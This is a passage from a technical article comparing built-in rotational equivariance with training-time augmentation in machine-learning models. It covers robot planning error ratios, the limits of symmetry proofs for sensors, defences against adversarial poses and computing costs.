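A robot that acts on a prediction changes the input to its next prediction, so a small orientation error can grow, whereas a wrong label on one photograph doesn't affect the next. In Wang's two-dimensional tests, the equivariance error of an ordinary model without full augmentation rose from 2.3% of its output after one step to 37% after 16 steps. The equivariant model's equivariance error did not grow, but its prediction error still grew about two-thousandfold over the 16 steps, because exact symmetry prevents only the part of the error that depends on orientation.

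Wang then tested the models in a closed loop, where a planner has to turn a simulated object to a target orientation. The planner tries many sequences of actions inside the world model, carries out the first action of the best sequence, and plans again from the new state. The score is the final orientation error on rotated tasks divided by the error on the same tasks unrotated.

| Model | Error ratio, rotated ÷ unrotated |
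|---|---|
| Built-in equivariance | 1.000 |
| Augmented over all rotations | 1.071 |
| No built-in symmetry, no augmentation | 1.401 |

Augmentation removed more than four fifths of the excess error. The remaining 7% is probably real but poorly measured. It comes from 288 tasks in a small simulation, spread over three training runs whose ratios varied by about 0.11. The augmented model did worse on 164 of the tasks, compared with 144 for an even split. For most purposes a 7% loss is tolerable. The result is also weak evidence about large robot models, which Wang didn't test.

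The ratio is exactly 1.000 only if the planner shares the symmetry. Wang showed why with a task in which an agent pushes a block on a flat surface to a target angle. The original planner kept each coordinate of a push between −1 and 1, so the longest push had length 1 along an axis but $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ along a diagonal. Turning the task by 45° changes how far the agent can push, so the best plan can change even though the model's predictions don't.

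With a circular limit and a search that rotates with the task, the equivariant model's final error was the same at every orientation in all 48 tasks, to within 0.00005°. An ordinary model with the same planner did 3.7° worse on rotated tasks. With the square limit, the equivariant model's error changed by up to 34° on individual tasks, but the average change was −0.7°, indistinguishable from zero. Someone who cares about the average could therefore keep the square limit, but getting the same behaviour at every orientation requires changing the planner as well as the network.

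### What a proof gives a reviewer

A regulator or customer may ask for evidence that rotating the input can't cause a failure. Built-in equivariance provides a proof about the architecture, which still holds after retraining. A reviewer can check the proof once, confirm that the code matches it, and then test the model at a single pose. Retraining an augmented network changes the function it computes, so engineers have to repeat the rotation tests, and even many random rotations can miss a rare failure.

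The proof may cover less than the reviewer expects. Kim and colleagues' guarantee holds only for calibrated readings that a program re-expresses in a rotated frame. It doesn't cover the changes in bias, scale, vibration and timing that can occur when a sensor is physically moved. On the wheeled robot, rotating the recorded readings in software changed GINIO's error by less than 0.001 m. Refitting the sensor by hand raised the error from about 0.10 m to 0.50 m, though some of that rise may be due to the robot driving different routes. A proof can't cover the complete SAVLA system, because the network that estimates the scene's rotation can be wrong.

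### Where augmentation is enough

In many applications, the user's own program sets the pose. Suppose it turns each molecule by a random rotation $R$, with every orientation equally likely, before the network processes it. If an attacker has already turned the molecule by $h$, the network receives it turned by $Rh$, which is also equally likely to be any orientation, so the attacker's choice of pose doesn't change the odds. In the invented example, if 3% of orientations are bad, the augmented model's error is then 2.8%, lower than the equivariant model's 4%. Random rotations remove systematic orientation errors from molecular simulations for the same reason.

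Rotating inputs at random doesn't stop an attacker from looking for molecules with many bad orientations, or from submitting the same molecule repeatedly until a rotation produces an error. The defence also needs the full group of rotations, because a random turn within ±30° doesn't cancel a chosen turn of 30°. With photographs, turning the image blurs it.

Later checks can reduce the harm from a bad pose. Suppose 20% of poses are bad, so the augmented model makes 76 errors per 1,000 inputs and the equivariant one makes 40. If a later calculation catches 95% of errors from either model, 3.8 errors per 1,000 remain for the augmented model and 2 for the equivariant one. With a difference that small, the user may prefer a faster network that can screen more candidates. This works only if the check is independent of the pose.

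Augmentation can also improve the average by allowing a different design. In *Pix2Act*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to predict its gripper's path as curves in the pictures from two cameras on its wrist. Because the curves lie in the picture, the training program can rotate both together to get a valid new example. Across ten simulated tasks with 100 demonstrations each, the method succeeded in an average of 75.2% of tests. An existing policy with built-in equivariance averaged 63.1% with three-dimensional input and 53.6% with images, although the three-dimensional version did better than *Pix2Act* on two of the tasks.

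The methods also represent movements differently and use different cameras, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of augmentation. The scores are averages, not worst-case results. They do show that a symmetric architecture isn't necessarily the best use of a designer's effort when the test scenes resemble the training scenes.

### What the symmetry costs to run

Shen and colleagues recommend choosing whichever model has the lower held-out loss for the same computing time. This rule works when the held-out poses are distributed like the poses encountered in use. It favours augmentation if the equivariant network runs many times slower. They expect much smaller differences between the two approaches for tasks with invariant outputs, such as predicting a molecule's properties, because distances and other invariant inputs are informative and quick to compute.

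Measurements from 2026 show that equivariant outputs don't always require extra computation either. GINIO needs fewer than half the operations of the ordinary network it outperformed, and about a tenth of the weights, since it uses the same weights for all three spatial coordinates. Fewer operations may not mean a shorter running time, because graphics processors run standard layers more efficiently than unusual ones. The rotation-consistent uncertainty method took 0.102 milliseconds per atom, compared with 0.094 for the method with one variance per axis, a difference within the measurement's spread. Both methods use an equivariant network underneath, so the comparison measures only the time added by the extra symmetry in the uncertainty, not by the whole architecture.

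Adding the symmetry to an ordinary network afterwards can take far more compute. Wang averaged such a network's outputs over the 60 rotations that leave an icosahedron unchanged. Each prediction took 85 times as long, and the equivariance error was still about 1% for rotations outside that group.
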